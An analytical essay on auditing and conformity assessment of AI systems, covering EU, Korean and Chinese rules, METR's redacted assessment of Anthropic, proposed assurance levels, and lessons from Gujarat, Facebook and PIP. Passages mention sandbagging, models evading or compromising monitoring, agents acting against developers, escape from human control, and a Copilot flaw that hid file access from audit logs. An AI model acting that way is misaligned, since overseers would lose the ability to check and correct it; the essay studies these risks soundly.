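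Microsoft works somewhat like this with its image generators. MAI-Image-2 started with the same basic safety filters as its predecessor. When Microsoft offered the model to software developers and built it into Bing Image Creator, each team added safeguards for its own users. These additions are essential because a filter that works for adults who type in English may fail in a product for children or in another language.

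Sharing also changes how errors spread. Suppose 60 products each need a logging component, and each component has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault that testers miss. If every product has its own component, there is a 70% chance that at least one is faulty, but usually only one or two products are affected. If all 60 share one component, there is a 2% chance of a fault, which would affect every product. The average number of faulty products is 1.2 in both cases.

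A shared component is still the better choice if the firm uses the savings to test it more thoroughly. It also lets the firm fix a fault in every product with one repair. But an assessor who sees the same test report in 60 files may mistake it for 60 separate confirmations. The assessor should examine a shared module more strictly than an ordinary one, then check that each product uses it within the limits of the original tests.

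Outside researchers found that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the Unified Audit Log, the central record of activity across Microsoft 365. Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries in a second set of logs, found no evidence of harm to customers, and corrected the fault. Copilot is not in general a high-risk system, but a provider of one could easily have relied on the Unified Audit Log to meet the Act's record-keeping requirement. That provider's technical file would have been wrong, as would the file for every other product that used Copilot's records in this way.

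A firm can limit the damage from a faulty component by recording which version of each component is in which product. When a fault appears, the firm can find the affected files, decide which products to correct or withdraw, and inform the authorities where the law requires it. Without this record, it would have to search hundreds of files while the products remained in use.

### The same system in several countries

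South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It places special duties on firms with "high-impact" AI in areas that include healthcare, energy, hiring and loans. A firm must check beforehand whether its system is high-impact and can ask the science ministry to confirm. The same option would help providers in the EU. If the system is high-impact, the firm must manage risks, explain results as far as possible, arrange human oversight and keep documents. The law encourages impact assessments and certification but does not generally make them a condition of sale. The government also promised at least a year without fines.

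China instead selects systems by their potential to influence public opinion or mobilise people. Since August 2023, it has required a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for public generative AI services that could do either. The assessment deals largely with content, including political content. Under technical requirements issued in 2024, a provider must have at least 2,000 test questions. If people check the answers, they must sample at least 1,000 questions and find at least 90% of the answers acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse.

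The three regimes would therefore pick different products from one firm's inventory.

| Product | EU | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-ranking tool for employers | High-risk, with internal control | Probably high-impact | Outside the generative AI rules if the public can't use it |
| Public general assistant | Depends on the purposes the provider allows | Mainly duties to inform users and label output | Security assessment and filing |

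The leading American assistants are mostly unavailable in mainland China, so having to meet both Chinese and European rules matters more to Chinese firms that sell abroad than to American ones. A Chinese provider could reuse little of its evidence in Europe. For example, a test of which political questions an assistant refuses does not show whether it ranks men and women fairly.

None of the three appears to accept another's assessment in place of its own. Article 39 of the AI Act allows assessors from outside the EU to do a notified body's work if their country has an agreement with the EU. The EU negotiated its agreements with countries such as the United States and Japan before the Act, and for other products. Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are recognized across borders, but they are voluntary.

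Medical AI suggests that the same system may need approval more than once as it enters new countries. Google obtained a CE marking for software that detects diabetic eye disease, but its partners in India and Thailand still had to obtain clearances before they could build the model into clinical care. Repeated approval did not prevent the software's spread, and it has now supported nearly a million screenings worldwide. Google does not report what the extra approvals cost or how long they took.

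A large firm can reduce the duplication by keeping one body of evidence and drawing a separate file from it for each country. Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws when it revised its internal standard, so that product teams could follow one set of requirements. A smaller firm can rarely afford this work. Even Microsoft has to run some tests locally, because a tool that ranks French applicants fairly may misjudge a Korean applicant's education or military service.

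## What outside assessors may see, and who pays them

Microsoft's and Google's published documents do not show whether a given product passed internal review. An outside assessor needs access to the firm's records to find out. The assessor is also more likely to report problems if its income does not depend on the firm.

### What each kind of access can reveal

To check a firm's claim that its general assistant will not help anyone break into a computer, for example, an assessor can query the system, inspect the model inside it, or read the firm's documents and question its staff.

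With *black-box* access, the assessor can only send the assistant requests and read its answers. This may reveal that the assistant refuses a plain request for attack code but writes the code for someone who calls it homework. It does not show how much damage the model could do if its safeguards failed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a detailed proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable models, therefore recommends that assessors also test versions without safeguards.

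With *white-box* access, the assessor can examine the model's parameters and internal activity, and can train it further. This lets the assessor look for sandbagging, where a model does worse on a test than it could, and check whether a little extra training brings back an ability the firm thought it had removed.

Neither kind of access shows how the firm behaves. If the assistant passes a safety test half the time and the firm runs the test five times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.5^5, or 97%, and the firm could report only that pass. The firm's logs would show the other runs. Decision records and interviews can show whether managers followed their own rules on releases, and whether the firm uses a more powerful model internally that no customer has seen.

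*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) makes a similar point about a firm's own auditors. Below a certain level of access, they can offer only limited assurance, and may be able to confirm what a policy is meant to do but not whether it works. Technical information such as model weights is the most dangerous to leak. Documents about how a company is organised are much less sensitive, so a firm has less justification for withholding them.

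### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, used unusually deep access to Anthropic's records to investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may develop new models faster than people can check them.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews. According to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic also supplied data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing power and the benchmark scores of internal models, as well as forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026)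 reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. The assessment therefore relied on records and interviews, with almost no testing.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

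The published evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Scores on Anthropic's version of a composite benchmark rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4. METR is more confident partly because of evidence that readers cannot see.

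Access revealed information that no test of a released model could have. In August, Anthropic wrote in the public version of a document that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and added that it seemed plausible it had exceeded that factor. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

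METR had also criticised Anthropic in May, when it found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions (METR, 2026). Anthropic kept working with METR afterwards and gave it more access.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

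According to METR, Anthropic removed the confidential details because they could help competing developers move faster. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had explained that some safety information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

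The reason is credible, because describing which training methods work best would help competitors, and faster competitors would worsen the problem METR was studying. But the same reason could be used to withhold information that was merely embarrassing, and readers cannot tell the difference. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Letting someone else read the full version is a partial remedy. Brundage and colleagues suggest sending unredacted audit reports to the firm's board and sometimes to regulators. They also describe an earlier case where METR read an unredacted safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. A second evaluator could do the same for METR's own report. Mowshowitz, who praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, wants Congress to see the whole report and supports a proposal to subpoena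 the company.

Redaction need not be this heavy. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study earlier in the year and gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to the evaluators' conclusions. The study examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes, a subject that probably reveals less about how to train a better model.

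METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models, but it still depended on the company in other ways. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

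In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic could still require some redactions. It also works with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

### General-purpose models in the EU

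METR's assessment was voluntary, and EU law would not have required anything like it. The AI Act's conformity assessment applies to high-risk systems, but a general-purpose model needs no certificate, declaration or CE marking before release, however capable it is. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing *systemic risk*, must instead evaluate the models and reduce the risks. They can rely on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they do so.

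Under the code, these developers should have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to running their own tests, and should give outside evaluators access after release. The two main exceptions to outside evaluation are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and when the developer searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

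Following the code does not give developers a presumption of conformity, although Brundage and colleagues write that it does. Signing is optional, and Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when their paper appeared in January 2026.

The code gives outside evaluators access to more companies than goodwill alone would. But the developer still chooses the evaluator, and the exception for when evaluators are scarce could matter if many models need testing in the same month.

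### Graded levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how thorough it was, because an auditor might report "we found no serious problems" after three weeks of queries or after three years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
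| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to the model, logs, records of computing power and interviews | Carelessness and cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
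| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models, data and staff | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several audit teams, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

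The paper recommends AAL-1 for all developers of frontier models (those no more than a year behind the best) and says the leading developers should reach AAL-2 soon. As of January 2026, it described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. Several of its authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

METR's work at Anthropic does not exactly match any one level. Its length, interviews and internal data resemble AAL-2, but it covered only one question, and Anthropic withdrew the check on computing power. An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the model it examined was the one in use.

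The dropped check raises the question of what an auditor should conclude when a firm refuses access. Under financial auditing standards, an auditor that cannot get enough evidence must qualify its opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI firms to draw an adverse inference if the firm has no adequate justification. This would penalize refusal, but it would be safe only if someone independent could decide whether the justification was adequate, because a firm may have a legitimate reason that the auditor dislikes.

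The paper also proposes that an audit conclusion lapse when its assumptions stop being true. Each conclusion would name the model version, safety settings and form of release it covers. Replacing the model would then suspend the conclusion until the auditor had reviewed the change. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, by contrast, can stay valid through such a replacement.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature. She says that companies do not make standardised claims about safety that an auditor could verify or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Cotra would prefer companies to publish more evidence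 so that a wider group of researchers could work out what the standards should be.

Brundage and colleagues reply in effect that openness is not enough, because some details are rightly secret and most people could not interpret them. Which position is stronger depends on the claim being checked. An auditor can already verify that a company ran a test before a release, or that it used no more than a stated amount of computing power. A confidential audit is much less suited to establishing whether a model is safe, because other researchers would need to see the evidence to judge the auditor's method.

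### Proposals in the US Congress

Public officials could demand access that private evaluators have to negotiate for. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals. None was law as of 4 December 2026, but all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

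Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. This would be close to a compulsory assessment for general-purpose models, which the EU lacks. But approval at release comes late if a model has already spent months doing research inside the company.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could examine internal models before release, and a company could not end their work by withdrawing permission. The draft would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

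Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Its evaluators might therefore have to assess systems without a pass mark, as auditors of the AI Act's requirements do now.

### The Gujarat experiment

Most outside assessors are private companies paid by the firms they assess. The best evidence on whether this distorts their reports comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

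*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with a different arrangement. According to 3ie, which supports evaluations of development programmes, 233 of the 473 plants in the sample entered the new system. The rest continued to choose and pay their auditors.

The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
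2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency returned to a random sample of plants, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated the measurements. These visits were called *back-checks*.
4. In the second year, auditors received a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard.

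The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. This is the more important result, because more honest reports would be of little use if factories ignored them. The regulator could punish serious violations, which gave the plants a reason to respond.

Random assignment of plants makes the comparison strong, but the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. A government that adopted central payment without the back-checks could not count on the same effect.

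### Facebook's privacy assessments

In November 2011, Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had shared information after telling users they could keep it private. The settlement order, which became final in 2012, required independent assessments of Facebook's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to carry them out.

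PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively enough to give reasonable assurance. In December 2015, Facebook had learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data through a personality quiz. The public learned the scale only in 2018, when Facebook estimated that it affected up to 87 million people.

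*The New York Times* reported in 2018 that PwC's 2013 assessment of Facebook's privacy programme had found only limited evidence that Facebook checked how certain device makers handled its users' data. PwC still judged the programme effective overall. The public version of the assessment left out the finding about device makers.

The FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook, which included a $5 billion penalty, required the FTC's approval of the company's assessor and gave the FTC the power to remove it. The assessor must gather and test evidence itself and may not rely mainly on management's statements. Facebook still pays the assessor, so the FTC evidently thought it more urgent to change how the assessor is chosen and how it works than who pays it.

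### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. Several hundred thousand women worldwide received its implants. PIP had paid TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to assess its quality system under EU medical-device law.

According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. With advance notice, PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010 when they inspected the factory.

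The claimant argued that invoices and delivery notes would have shown TÜV Rheinland that PIP was not buying enough medical silicone. The Court held that a notified body had no general duty to examine such records, test devices or make unannounced visits. The body had to take all necessary steps only once it had evidence of a possible problem, which an assessor is unlikely to find if it examines only what the manufacturer chooses to show it.

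Courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland owed victims compensation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected one claimant's case in 2017, while the Paris Court of Appeal held the company liable to other victims in 2021. EU law now requires assessors to make unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers.

### How far these cases apply to AI

Payment by the client does not fully explain either failure. Facebook's assessor relied largely on the company's own account of its controls, and PIP committed fraud against an assessor with limited legal duties. A publicly funded assessor that read only prepared documents could have missed the same things. The two cases support deeper access and surprise checks more than they support any particular way of paying assessors.

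The Gujarat study is better evidence about payment, but pollution is easier to audit than AI. Two technicians who measure the same chimney in the same fortnight should get similar readings, which they can compare with a legal limit. Honest assessors of the CV-ranking software can measure bias in different ways, so an agency that repeated their work could not always tell a corrupt report from one that used a different method.

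Back-checks could still work well for AI once there is a fixed testing method. A firm can preserve the exact version of its software that the auditor tested, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. A second assessor could repeat a random sample of the tests on that version. If the auditor had misreported one result in ten, repeating 30 tests would give a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported result, assuming each repetition shows whether the original was right. For a model whose answers vary, the second assessor would have to run each test several times.

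Gujarat also had hundreds of industrial plants, while only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. A regulator could randomly assign auditors to thousands of hiring tools. Random assignment would be less useful for the most capable models if only three evaluators were qualified, particularly if one of them had a conflict of interest.

### Possible remedies

The EU has adopted part of the Gujarat arrangement. Under Article 75 of the AI Act, the Commission chooses the notified body, but the firm still pays it directly and nobody has to repeat its tests. In other cases the provider chooses the notified body, which must still meet legal independence rules. The Digital Services Act lets platforms change auditors, as X did after a bad report. Assigning auditors at random would prevent such switching at little cost where enough auditors exist.

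A pooled fund would go further, because the audited company would no longer pay its assessor directly. Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources of funding, including regulators, insurers, business customers in high-risk sectors and a levy on the whole industry. They do not choose among these because there is little evidence on how well they work. Insurers have a strong interest in knowing the true risk of a claim, but less interest in harms that rarely lead to one, such as unfair treatment by a ranking tool, which rejected applicants seldom discover.

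Liability could make auditors more careful, but it works poorly if false reports rarely come to light. Suppose an auditor expects another €4 million in fees from a client, and a negative conclusion would raise the chance of losing that client by 30 percentage points. An honest negative report then costs the auditor €1.2 million on average. If a false report has a 5% chance of being detected, the auditor would need to expect damages of more than €24 million to be better off telling the truth. Back-checks that raised the chance of detection to 50% would lower that threshold to €2.4 million.

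Researchers and journalists can find faults that a paid auditor missed or left out. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to platforms' data. With AI models, many security researchers have a more basic problem, because their tests break the developer's terms of use. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour that would protect good-faith tests by researchers who follow established practices. The safe harbour would cost little, but it would only give outsiders permission to query a model, not to see what happens inside the company.

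The same paper proposes an oversight board for auditors, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The US board sets standards, inspects audits and can bar auditors from the work. Europe's accreditation bodies do something similar for certifiers, but no such body supervises the auditors of online platforms. A board for AI would need to re-examine completed audits as well as check auditors' qualifications, because TÜV Rheinland was an officially designated body throughout the PIP affair.

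### Cost, secrecy and scarce staff

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. If ten companies each needed a $5 million audit every year and had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.05% on that revenue would cover the $50 million total. But for a small vendor, even the cheapest level in the proposal would cost more than the average AI product was worth in CEPS's study for the Commission, about €176,000. Small vendors need narrower checks, such as a bias test that follows a fixed method.

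Trade secrets are a more serious problem, but companies already share them with financial auditors and potential buyers. Auditors of AI firms can work on the company's premises and devices, and a firm can divide the most sensitive material among several people. Software can also let an evaluator run a private test on a private model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this method, so far only on small systems not in commercial use. These arrangements keep secrets from leaking through the auditor, but they do not settle how much the auditor may publish, which was the problem in METR's case. Some redactions could expire after a year or two, once the methods they hide are no longer new.

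Expertise is hardest to supply. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR's assessment of one question at one company took about 27 person-weeks. At that rate, answering 20 such questions a year at each of six companies would take roughly 70 people. That seems possible for frontier developers, but it would leave few specialists for everyone else. Access is also of limited use without good methods. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

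The shortage makes ordinary independence rules hard to apply. Some professions treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor that served only five frontier developers would get at least 20% of its fees from one of them. Many experts also own shares in the companies they would examine, and those who have left a private company may be unable to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the audited company and require everyone else on the team to disclose any they hold. Recent employees could still advise on narrow technical questions, under a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the result.
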